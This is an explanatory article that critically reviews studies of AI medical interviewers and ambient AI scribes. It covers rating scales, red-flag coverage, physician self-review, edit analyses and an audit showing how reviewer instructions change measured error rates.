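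An actor played each case in three text chats, one with the AI, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. The study included 20 physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience, ten nurse practitioners with a median of eight years, and ten physician assistants with a median of six years.

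The AI ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced several times. It took a general history, made a provisional list of diagnoses, and asked further questions to test that list. It then summarized the conversation and invited the patient to correct the summary. A separate component wrote the note from the transcript and entered "N/A" where the transcript had no information. The clinicians wrote their notes in an online form right after the chat and could look back at the transcript.

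Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts alongside the transcripts. They could edit any section, and either send the patient message or request a follow-up consultation. Another 19 independent physicians rated the interviews and both versions of the notes. Stutz and Harris report in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (2025) that the actors, overseeing physicians and raters were blinded to who had conducted the interview. The AI's much longer replies and notes may have revealed this.

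### The modified QNOTE

The Google version replaces QNOTE's 12 elements with six parts: the chief complaint, the four SOAP sections and the message to the patient. Raters answer three questions about each part on a five-point scale.

| Item | What the rater judges | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the section contains the clinically relevant information from the dialogue | Omissions, especially clinically significant ones |
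| Accuracy | Whether every statement has support in the dialogue and fits the other sections | Unsupported claims, especially potentially harmful ones |
| Readability | Whether the section is clear, organized, concise and puts important information first | Text that is hard to follow or badly organized |

Raters must ignore flaws in the dialogue when scoring all three items. This separates the evaluation of the note from the evaluation of the interview, but it also makes full marks harder to get after a thorough interview, because there is more to record.

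Concision is only one part of the readability item, so a long note can score well if it is clear and well organized. The PDQI-9, by contrast, has a separate item for succinctness, and Suki's scribe got its lowest score on that item.

### Better notes, incomplete interviews

Raters scored the AI's unedited notes significantly higher than both groups' notes for completeness, accuracy and readability. But the AI missed three or four of the ten red flags in an average interview.

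| Measure | AI | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flags covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Confabulations in notes | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Record sufficient for later care | 80.0% | 53.3% | 75.0% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The clinicians' interviews had larger gaps than the AI's, so the AI did better on both evaluations. But a hospital that saw only the note ratings would not know that about a third of the red flags never came up.

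The AI's lead on the notes also varied by section. Both groups of clinicians did better on the Objective section, which the AI often left empty even though the actors had readings such as temperature and blood pressure to report. The Subjective section, which holds most of the pertinent positives and negatives, was less complete and less readable than the other sections. In several sections, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did about as well as the AI.

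The paper calls hallucinations "confabulations" and describes the clinicians' equivalent as misremembering. In one case, the AI missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that gallbladder inflammation was less likely. The omission had in effect become a false pertinent negative, which affected the diagnosis.

### One ulcer, two interviews

The paper prints the conversations about a 47-year-old woman with a stomach ulcer, and they show why the two evaluations can give different results. The AI didn't ask whether she had vomited blood. When it summarized the conversation and asked what it had missed, she said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of stomach bleeding. The AI put this in the note.

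The clinician from the nurse practitioner and physician assistant group asked the patient directly about blood in her stool or vomit. The patient mentioned the coffee grounds and some black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. The AI's summary of its own interview contains nothing about the stools. This clinician also asked for vital signs and got four readings for the Objective section.

She told the AI that she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers, but the AI left it out of the summary it gave her to confirm. The clinician's note lists only her acid-reducing drug, omeprazole. Under the modified QNOTE, neither note should lose marks for a fact that came up only in the other interview.

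The clinician's note also states that the patient takes no blood thinners. Nobody asked about them, but she had said she took no regular medication. The clinicians' instructions let them include facts they could reasonably infer from the conversation, but the raters' instructions required evidence in the dialogue. A rater could reasonably treat the statement about blood thinners as either a sound inference or an unsupported claim.

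Evaluators face a similar choice when scoring the interview. They can count the questions asked, to measure the interviewer's skill, or the facts gathered, to measure what the next clinician will know. Besides collecting human ratings, the researchers used a version of Gemini to check red-flag coverage, and it gave credit only for a specific question about the item. Under that rule, the AI would get no credit for the coffee grounds, even though that detail appeared in the note. Vedadi and colleagues report that the automated results were in line with the human ratings.

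### What editing changed

The overseeing physicians thought there was a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of sections. This was most common in the Plan, at 50% for the AI's notes, 60% for the physicians' and 58% for the other group's. They also shortened the AI's notes more often than the others, for example by deleting its justification for the list of diagnoses.

The independent raters saw little benefit from editing. It improved completeness more for the clinicians' notes than for the AI's, and didn't clearly improve the accuracy or readability of any of the notes. After editing, the AI's list of diagnoses was better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13. A sign test on those 17 cases gives p = 0.049.

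That is weak evidence that the physicians did harm. Vedadi and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as one explanation, because the AI's diagnoses scored well initially and had more room to fall. The physicians' diagnoses, which started lower, improved in 12 cases, and the other group's in 10. The editors and raters may also have wanted different things from a note. In interviews, some overseeing physicians said they edited with billing or other clinicians in mind.

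Average ratings can also hide the most important edits. The researchers found that overseeing physicians consistently corrected confabulations. In the ulcer case, the physician added a warning to the AI's message telling the patient to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood. Editing can't supply information that nobody asked the patient for. To get it, the physician had to request a follow-up consultation, which happened in four of the AI's 60 cases.

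### Did length help the AI's scores?

The AI's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians', though the paper gives no word counts. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between length and ratings but acknowledge that length may have affected completeness scores. They suggest the AI's notes might be longer because its interviews elicited more relevant information.

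A richer interview shouldn't have raised the completeness score, because the raters were supposed to ignore anything the dialogue had failed to elicit. If it did, some raters were scoring the interview and the note together. Checking each note against a list of the facts in its transcript would show how complete the note itself was.

Long notes can also be harder to review. Overseeing physicians took slightly longer to review the AI's cases than the clinicians' cases, and some complained that the AI's Subjective section was one large paragraph. Reviewing an AI case still took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier Google study.

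### Unnamed tests and single ratings

The paper marks significant results with stars but names neither the statistical tests nor any correction for multiple comparisons. An earlier AMIE paper, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), reports using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on the ratings with a false discovery rate correction, and leaving out cases where a rater had chosen "Cannot rate". The g-AMIE researchers may have done the same, but readers can't assume so.

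This matters because the note ratings alone allow 36 comparisons before editing (six parts, three items and two control groups) and another 36 afterwards. If there were no true differences, 72 tests at the 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average. How "Cannot rate" answers are handled also matters, because raters chose that option mainly for empty Objective sections, where the AI was weakest.

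The red-flag result is more statistically reliable. The AI led the nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 12.5 percentage points and the physicians by almost twice as much. In a paired t test on 60 cases, even the smaller lead is significant unless the standard deviation of the differences is above about 48 points, which would require the differences to vary enormously from case to case. This calculation treats the cases as independent, although each clinician probably saw about three of them.

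Stutz and Harris add that each case was rated only once, even though the team had seen significant disagreement among raters in earlier studies. We therefore don't know how far a second physician would have agreed with the ratings.

### A contest on the AI's terms

The clinicians normally see or hear their patients, but in this study they had to type. They also had to withhold any diagnosis or advice, even when the actor asked for it, and had not been trained to do so. Raters judged 90.0% of the AI's interviews to be free of individual medical advice, compared with 91.7% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' interviews and 71.7% of the physicians'.

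The restriction may also have hurt the physicians' questioning. Medical schools often teach students to link each question to a possible diagnosis, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that keeping quiet about the diagnosis may have disrupted this habit. A separate component checked the AI's replies for advice, so its interviewing component could focus on the history.

Stutz and Harris conclude that the workflow would "likely significantly underestimate clinicians' capabilities", and that the results don't show g-AMIE to be superior to clinicians. A later Google study supports their caution. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), the AI scored 0.86 out of 1 for case-specific history-taking, and physicians who also used video scored 0.78 (adjusted p = 0.001). The AI's lead was much smaller than the 24-point lead on red flags in the g-AMIE study. The two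 studies used different cases, scoring and AI systems, so the switch to video is only one possible reason for the smaller gap. The later study's published scores cover the consultation, not a clinical note.

### Who decides what the interviewer should ask?

A red-flag score depends on the list of red flags, which reflects the diagnoses the case writer has in mind. An interviewer gets no credit for a good question that the writer didn't think of.

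Vedadi and colleagues also write that even a high-performing clinician wouldn't be expected to cover most of the possible red flags, because the lists are deliberately broad and nobody has set a minimum for a safe consultation. A clinician who has already found strong evidence for one diagnosis can reasonably skip several questions. So the physicians' 40% and the AI's 64% don't establish whether their interviews were safe.

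Diagnostic accuracy gives some idea of how much the gaps mattered. The AI's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other group. The automated rater that produced these figures used the same underlying model as g-AMIE, though the human raters also preferred the AI's diagnoses. The AI evidently recognized most of these conditions despite the missed questions, but those questions could still matter for a patient with a second problem.

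A better checklist would come from several clinicians who each write down, before seeing the answer key, what they would need to know. Items most of them listed could count as critical.

### The limits of an actor's story

An actor playing a patient knows only what the written case says. If the interviewer asks about something the case doesn't mention, the actor has to improvise, and a casual "no" becomes a pertinent negative that nobody planned. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports this problem with a patient simulated by software. The case didn't specify whether the patient had ever had psychotherapy, and the simulated patient described past therapy in one interview and denied it in two others.

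Human actors' answers vary too. In the ulcer case, the patient told the AI she had seen the coffee grounds both times she vomited, but told the clinician she had seen them only once. Such differences add noise to a paired comparison because the interviewers aren't questioning exactly the same patient.

In the psychiatric study, when the interview hadn't clearly elicited a piece of information, clinicians tended to mark it as unclear or not addressed, and they did so for half of the fields on average. The language model was more likely to give a definite answer, so a note drafted this way could record a "no" to a question that nobody asked.

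Actors can also be too helpful. The woman with the ulcer volunteered her most alarming symptom at the end of the AI's interview, which a frightened or embarrassed patient might not do. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played the patients and held back critical facts, such as how earlier treatments had worked, until the AI had built rapport and asked about them properly. An AI system trained on simulated interviews got higher transcript ratings than its untrained version in 46 of 60 paired cases. Withholding facts better tests how well the AI asks questions, but the ratings covered only the transcripts, so they don't show whether a note would have recorded the answers.

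### What real patients add

Real patients bring unscripted problems, and researchers can follow them to find out what was wrong with them. Three studies from 2026 used real patients, but none had raters score a complete clinical note drafted from an AI interview.

Brodeur and colleagues had 100 patients at the Boston clinic chat with a version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. The researchers checked patients' records eight weeks after the visit, and the AI's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Three blinded evaluators rated the conversations, diagnoses and treatment plans. They did not rate the summary that went to the patient's physician, so the study did not test the quality of the AI's notes.

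The evaluators found no significant difference in quality between the AI's diagnoses and the physicians' (p = 0.6). That doesn't show that the two were equivalent, and the physicians had received the AI's list before the visit, so their diagnoses weren't independent. The patients were also easier to interview safely than many others, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints, known pregnancies and people who had only a phone to chat on.

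A patient's record can show the final diagnosis, but not what the patient would have told the AI if it had asked. To measure how completely the AI interviews real patients, a clinician could question a sample of them again from a fixed list, soon after the chat, and count the relevant facts the AI had missed. Patients would have only just remembered some of those facts, so it would be useful to compare the results with those of a second interview by the AI.

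In the Chinese trial of PreA, described in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, specialists rated the AI's referral reports more helpful than the control reports. But the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have seemed more helpful.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), blinded clinicians also rated AI-written summaries, but these were meant to help patients prepare for an appointment and were not clinical notes. The 802 participants, all American adults, used either a chatbot that followed a structured preparation process or a control chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. Three clinicians divided 272 completed sessions among themselves and read each conversation beside its summary.

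Clinicians rated every step of the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of sessions with the structured chatbot and 50.6% of control sessions, a difference of 16.6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 4 to 29). They knew only what came up in the conversation, so they couldn't tell what the patient had left out. Tan and colleagues designed the chatbot to gather just enough background to prepare the patient, not a full history. Clinicians' ratings showed no significant correlation with patients' ratings, which suggests that an expert's opinion of such a summary is a poor predictor of how useful the patient found it.

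The third study, *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history* (Besnier, Bonnet and Coudert, 2026), is more about recording than interviewing. It compared two versions of the histories of 942 new patients seen by 204 French general practitioners. The practitioner asked all the questions and took notes while Nabla, an AI scribe, listened. The researchers counted the past illnesses, operations, allergies and other items in each version, but didn't have anyone rate a whole note.

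| Type of history | Items recorded by practitioners | Items recorded by AI | AI items that practitioners kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | 68 | 83 | 90% |
| Pregnancy and birth | 114 | 459 | 75% |
| Past medical problems | 1,707 | 2,484 | 25% |
| Family history other than cancer | 323 | 1,683 | 11% |

Both versions came from the same conversation, so the extra items were things the practitioners had heard but not written down. Some were important, such as diabetes during a pregnancy. Others, such as an old cough or a sprained ankle, were true but of little use, and practitioners complained about the time spent sifting through them. The practitioners also judged that patients had reported about 92% of what the AI recorded, but no third party checked this. The AI recorded five times as many family history items as the practitioners did, but they found less worth keeping in this category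 than in any other.

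## Physicians checking their own drafts in practice: the UC Davis pilot

The French practitioners judged AI-recorded histories of their own patients. At UC Davis Health, a university hospital system in California, 31 physicians judged whole draft notes about theirs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that these physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts. Omissions were the most common error, but 94.7% of the drafts were "free from significant errors". That figure depends on which errors count as significant and on how much a physician remembers of a visit several hours later.

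### Four questions about each draft

The researchers wanted a check quick enough to use on a large scale, so their survey asked about only four types of error.

| Error type | What the physician looked for |
|---|---|
| Accidental inclusion | Something that came up in the visit but is wrong in the draft or attributed to the wrong person |
| Accidental omission | Information the physician would have included if writing the note without the AI |
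| Hallucination | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed |
| Bias | Something included or left out that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients |

Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter their answers. A physician who found an error also rated the harm it could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). An irrelevant detail about the patient's ability to use a computer got a 1, and an electrocardiogram reported as an echocardiogram got a 2. A false statement that the patient was on methadone got a 3. An instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, got a 4.

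| Severity | Inclusion | Omission | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 17 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Drafts affected | 33 (9.3%) | 64 (18.0%) | 41 (11.5%) | 4 (1.1%) |

Physicians gave each draft one rating per error type, so a draft that left out six facts adds one to the omission column, just like a draft that left out one. Omissions make up 45% of the 142 ratings, but this share can't be compared with the higher shares in the Oregon studies because raters there counted every missing fact.

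Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more serious. Physicians rated 22% of them 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions.

Inclusions and hallucinations can be hard to tell apart. If the draft gives the wrong dose of a drug, the physician has to remember whether anyone mentioned that dose in order to choose a category. The bias question is even harder to answer from one draft. Software would be biased if it recorded pain less fully for some groups of patients than for others, but a physician could see this only by comparing many notes.

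### What "free from significant errors" means

Taylor and colleagues counted an error as significant if the physician rated it 4 or 5. Nineteen of the 356 drafts had at least one such error, and the other 337 (94.7%) had none. Of those 337, 242 (68% of all drafts) raised no concerns, and 95 had errors rated 1 to 3. These 95 count as free from significant errors even if they wrongly state that a patient is on methadone.

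Lowering the threshold to 3 would make a noticeable difference. Based on the table, between 23 and 55 drafts had an error rated 3 or higher, so between 85% and 94% had none. The exact figure is unknown because the paper doesn't report how often errors rated 3 occurred in the same draft as other errors.

Some of the 242 drafts probably had errors too. The researchers' table puts a severity of 0 in the same row as "no concerns", but their examples of errors rated 0 include advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave. This is a hallucination even if it is harmless, so the true share of drafts with hallucinations is probably a little above 11.5%.

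The choice of denominator also affects how safe the drafts appear. Serious errors affected 5.3% of drafts but made up 16% of error ratings. The first figure is more useful to a clinician deciding how carefully to read each draft, and the second to one who has found an error and wonders whether it is serious.

Taylor and colleagues also combined the ratings into a quality score. Each error type starts at 1 point and loses 0.2 points per step of severity, so a perfect draft scores 4. A draft with a single error of the highest severity scores 3.0, which is better than the 2.8 for a draft with an inclusion, an omission and a hallucination all rated 2. The median score of 4.0 shows only that at least half the drafts had no reported concerns.

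### What the physician knows and forgets

A physician who was in the room can catch errors that nobody could find by reading the note alone. If a draft wrongly says "The patient has diabetes," only someone who knows the patient would notice. The physician also knows which treatment they intended and any findings that nobody said aloud, such as how the abdomen felt. One physician noticed that a draft said to increase a dose if symptoms improved, which contradicted the plan.

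This knowledge also affects what counts as an omission, because the reference standard is the note the physician would have written alone. A missing examination finding counts against the draft, even if nobody said it aloud, but a fact the patient mentioned doesn't count if the physician wouldn't have written it down. That could hide a lot of omissions, since most clinicians' notes on the recorded VA visits left out something the patient had raised.

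Physicians assessed the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments came more than 21 hours after it. By then they had probably seen several other patients. The delay matters most for omissions, because to notice one, the physician has to remember a fact that isn't in the draft. Suppose the woman with chest pain mentioned her father's heart attack while her physician was looking at a test result. If the scribe and the physician both missed it, the survey would record no omission.

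Invented negatives may be even harder to catch. A physician who asks almost every patient with chest pain about leg swelling could easily believe, four hours later, that they asked this patient too. Reading "denies leg swelling" in the draft might strengthen that false memory. Self-review is therefore a poor way to find false pertinent negatives, especially routine ones.

The physicians also knew that software had written the drafts, and they had volunteered to try it, which may have made them lenient. Nobody else rated the same drafts, so the study can't show whether a colleague would have agreed about the errors or their severity. The scale's lowest point covers negligible risk to "the patient, physician, or health system", so someone worried about a lawsuit and someone worried about the patient could rate the same error differently.

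In the MedStar study, residents found errors in 70% of the drafts they checked from scripted visits, compared with 32% at UC Davis. The products, visits and definitions differed, so the gap is only weak evidence that the treating physicians at UC Davis missed or tolerated some errors.

A second reviewer with a recording could help measure how much physicians miss. Suppose a physician finds 20 omissions in a set of drafts, the reviewer independently finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The physician caught half of the reviewer's 30, so the physician's 20 are probably about half of the true total, which would be around 40. The total could well be higher, because both will tend to notice the same obvious omissions. Taylor and colleagues recommend that future studies use several reviewers and recorded transcripts.

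### Which notes did they check?

The 356 drafts were 4.7% of the 7,545 the scribe produced. Even with so small a share, a random sample of 356 would give a fairly precise estimate of the rate of serious errors. If the drafts were random and independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.4% to 8.2%, or roughly 260 to 620 of all the drafts produced.

But the sample wasn't random. The researchers asked each physician to assess ten drafts on each of two days, which would have produced 620 assessments, but they got 57% of that despite repeated reminders. Physicians might have skipped long, messy drafts when they were running late, which would make the software look better, or filled in the survey mainly when something had gone wrong, which would make it look worse. If the 264 missing drafts had serious errors twice as often as the others, the rate for all 620 would be 7.6% instead of 5.3%.

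The survey also underrepresented heavy users' drafts. Physicians produced between 10 and 809 drafts each, but most assessed about 11. The heaviest user produced 11% of the pilot's drafts but, if they assessed the median number, only 3% of the assessments. The results therefore describe the average physician's drafts better than they describe the average draft. If physicians used the scribe more when it worked well for them, the error rate across all 7,545 drafts could be lower than the survey suggests. Physicians also chose when to use the scribe, so these figures exclude visits for which they thought it unsuitable.

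Drafts from one physician also aren't independent, because they share a speaking style, a type of patient and a rater. For example, the three otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) reported no concerns in any of their 26 drafts. If each draft had the sample's overall 32% chance of a concern, this would happen less than once in 20,000 times. Either the scribe worked unusually well in their clinics or the otolaryngologists had a higher threshold for reporting an error.

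The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of drafts per physician and ρ is the correlation between drafts from the same physician. With 12 drafts each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the variance roughly doubles. The 356 drafts then provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the interval for serious errors widens to about 3% to 10%. The paper reports neither this correlation nor an interval.

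A hospital could avoid most of the selection problem by having a computer pick visits at random from the scribe's log, in proportion to each physician's use of the scribe. Physicians could still ignore requests to assess their drafts, but the researchers could at least compare the visits physicians assessed with those they didn't.

A pilot in Hawaii had similar weaknesses. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports on 79 clinicians who produced more than 25,600 notes with Abridge. The clinicians rated 494 of their notes, or about 2%. According to the paper's text, 86.6% of these got a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 82.5% did for thoroughness, but the counts in its table give 84.6% and 80.8%. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing is prone to bias and unsuited to an in-depth analysis of note quality.

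### Outside readers in Denmark

Outside raters have no stake in the software, but they also have no independent knowledge of the visit. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* (Olsen, Harbig and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from 20 general practitioners before and after they started using a scribe called Noteless. Each practitioner contributed about 12 notes from each period, totaling 239 before and 236 after. Two physicians from outside the project, a general practitioner and a hospital rheumatologist, read the final notes in random order without knowing which period they came from. They rated each note from 1 to 5 on overall quality, structure and how well another clinician could follow the patient's course.

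| Item | Reviewer 1, before and after | Reviewer 2, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 4.00, 4.63 | 4.58, 4.44 | 4.29, 4.53 |
| Structure | 4.00, 4.66 | 4.60, 4.52 | 4.30, 4.60 |
| Clarity | 4.26, 4.75 | 4.58, 4.70 | 4.42, 4.73 |

The average quality score rose by 0.24 points, with a published 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.37. Olsen and colleagues sensibly averaged each practitioner's notes first and compared 20 pairs of averages. They seem to have multiplied the standard error by 1.96, the large-sample value, instead of 2.09, the correct value for 20 pairs, but this makes the interval only slightly too narrow.

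The bigger uncertainty is that the two reviewers disagreed about whether quality had improved at all. One reviewer's average rose by 0.63 points and the other's fell by 0.14. The interval allows for variation among practitioners but not among reviewers, so another pair of reviewers could have produced a decline. Agreement on individual notes was also low, with intraclass correlations between 0.19 and 0.34. The researchers suggest that hospital physicians want detail while general practitioners want a quick overview. They call the blinded ratings supportive rather than confirmatory. The practitioners' ratings of their own notes rose for structure but hardly changed for overall quality.

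Neither reviewer could check whether a note was accurate, because they had no access to the patient's record and the system deleted the audio immediately and the transcript within 24 hours. A tidy note containing "denies leg swelling" would get high marks for structure and clarity whether or not anyone had asked the patient about it, and could easily outscore an accurate note full of abbreviations.

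Physicians could spot some problems by reading the draft. A chest-pain note that doesn't mention breathlessness looks incomplete to any physician, and a contradiction between the history and the plan is visible in the text. But nothing in the draft would show that an unexpected fact, such as a recent long flight, had been left out.

Clarity is still worth measuring because Danish patients are expected to get online access to their general practice notes from January 2027 and will need to understand them. The reviewers' scores are reasonable evidence of how clear the notes are, although both reviewers were physicians rather than patients.

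Another problem is that the before-and-after design compares notes about different patients. The practitioners could leave out consultations they considered unsuitable, and they didn't have to record why. If some left out consultations where the scribe had performed badly, the later notes would look better than they should.

### Errors in the draft and errors in the chart

The Danish reviewers read notes that practitioners had already edited and approved, while the UC Davis physicians assessed raw drafts. Estimating the error rate for one kind of note from the other requires knowing how many errors clinicians catch and how many new ones they introduce when editing.

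If the UC Davis physicians corrected 80% of the serious errors in their drafts, about 1.1% of the final notes would still contain one, or about 80 of the 7,545. If they corrected 95%, about 20 notes would. The study didn't measure what share they corrected, and following up the 356 assessed drafts wouldn't reveal it, because physicians who have just reported a serious error in a survey will almost certainly fix it, but may not read the other 7,189 drafts as closely.

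The Danish study has the opposite gap. Olsen and colleagues didn't measure how much the practitioners edited the drafts, so the higher average scores could reflect good drafts or careful rewriting of poor ones. A hospital choosing a product needs to know which, because rewriting takes time. If researchers kept the draft, the final note and the recording from the same visits, they could measure both kinds of error and see which ones the clinician corrected.

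### What edits can and can't show

Edits are an attractive measure of quality because software can collect them from every note without a survey. The scribe's vendor supplied UC Davis with figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the drafts unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The percentage of words changed is a poor measure of how serious the errors were. Deleting "denies leg swelling" from a 300-word note changes 1% of the words, while turning long paragraphs into short phrases may change half of them without correcting any facts. The otolaryngologists reported no concerns about their drafts, yet the median share of words changed was 34.4% in their 21 notes with editing data. In family practice, the median was 8.3%.

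Physicians edited about 85% of drafts but reported errors in 32%. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that physicians edited about half of all drafts for reasons other than an error worth rating.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, compared drafts with final text in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. They sorted 713 edited passages by content, and a passage could fall into several categories.

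| Content of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Switching between everyday and medical terms | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

So most edits changed clinical content, not just wording, but not all of them corrected errors. For example, changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" adds useful detail to a statement that was already true. The researchers also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so we can't tell from their results how many drafts needed editing, or what clinicians missed in the drafts they didn't edit.

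To find out why clinicians make these changes, the same group interviewed 30 of them. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 17 of the 30 described correcting inaccuracies, such as a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's. Twenty-five described edits for billing, for legal protection or to express the right degree of certainty. For example, a surgeon might add the number of weeks of physical therapy because an insurer requires it before approving an operation. Twenty-six wanted to make the note more professional or quicker to read.

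The interviews also provide some of the best evidence about pertinent negatives. Several clinicians said they added negatives that they had asked about but the scribe had left out, and some found that it recorded screening questions only when the answer was positive. A reviewer without the recording would probably miss these omissions. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the 30 participants were frequent or especially engaged users and could only describe omissions they had noticed.

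Edits to certainty are especially hard to interpret. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final text in 62,811 note sections. When clinicians reworded passages, they added hedging words, such as "likely", in 4,803 sections and removed them from 3,135. If the physician said "possibly a disc herniation" and the draft stated it as fact, adding the hedge corrects an error. If the physician said it was a herniation and became more cautious after the visit, the draft correctly recorded what was said. Without a recording, a reviewer can't tell these two edits apart. Zhou and colleagues also counted "or" and "if" as hedging words, so some of the changes may be unrelated to certainty.

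Taylor and colleagues plan to keep monitoring how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all. A sudden change would be a good reason to investigate. If the share of unedited drafts rose from 15% to 40%, for example, the software might have improved, or physicians might have stopped reading carefully. Checking a random sample of the unedited notes against their recordings would help show which had happened.

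## How the error rate changes with the reviewer's instructions: an audit of 565 notes

Each physician in the UC Davis pilot decided alone which errors were worth reporting, and the study couldn't measure how much those decisions affected its error rate. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for AI reviewers in *One note in three*. They found at least one error in 31.3% of notes by three commercial scribes. When they repeated the review on a fifth of the notes with a different reviewer or different instructions, the error rate ranged from 28% to 97%.

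### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

None of the 142 consultations involved a real patient. Fifty-seven are the acted British consultations that Moramarco and colleagues used, and 45 are simulated American visits from a public dataset called ACI-Bench. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C worked from audio, and Scribe A worked from transcripts. Scribe A wrote two versions of each note, so it produced half of the 565 notes.

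AI models did almost all the reviewing, in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, read each note against its transcript twelve times. Eleven readings each looked for one kind of error, such as wrong doses or omissions, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated each candidate's importance, and the researchers dropped those it rated low. That left 5,898.
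3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately checked each remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if the note was at all defensible. A third model settled the 812 disagreements. This panel accepted 618 candidates.

The same mistake could appear in the findings of several readings, and the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Their main result is therefore the share of notes with at least one finding, which duplicates can't inflate.

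Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had an error, with a 95% interval of 27.0% to 35.6%. Most consultations produced four notes, and notes from the same consultation are not independent, so the interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples whole consultations. Each round draws 142 consultations at random from the original 142, allowing repeats, and calculates the share of their notes with an error. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds. Treating all 565 notes as independent would have given 27.6% to 35.3%, so the correction made little difference here.

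The choice of consultations mattered more. The panel found errors in 43.4% of notes on the acted British consultations, but in only 13.5% of notes on the ten consultations written by an author who didn't know about the planted details. The interval doesn't cover this uncertainty because it holds the mixture of sources fixed.

### Invented and reversed findings

Some of the 618 findings involve information a clinician needs to weigh one diagnosis against another. In one visit, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination showed swelling and redness, but scribe C's note recorded both as denied. This turned two pertinent positives into false pertinent negatives. The audit has 16 findings of this kind, from four consultations.

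Another group of 20 findings, from eight consultations, consists of advice that the clinician never gave and negative answers to questions that nobody asked. The second kind is the same error as "denies leg swelling" in the chest-pain draft. The panel rated only four of the 20 as highly important, but a separate AI grading against a written severity scale put 15 in the top category, which is for errors that could plausibly change care.

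Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section describing the rash. A later reader would think a clinician had seen the rash, but the description came only from the patient. The researchers found this problem in ten consultations but couldn't calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations took place by telephone.

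The opposite error, an invented pertinent positive, can be just as dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. A clinician who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

### Same notes, different instructions

For the central experiment, the researchers drew 115 whole notes containing 1,295 candidate errors that Claude Opus 5 had already judged under the strict instruction. The model then judged them again under a lenient instruction, with the same notes, transcripts and settings.

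The strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate error if it concerned a documentation convention, a justified inference or something clinically immaterial. It ended with "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." The lenient instruction asked what an informal reviewer would want corrected before signing, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
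|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

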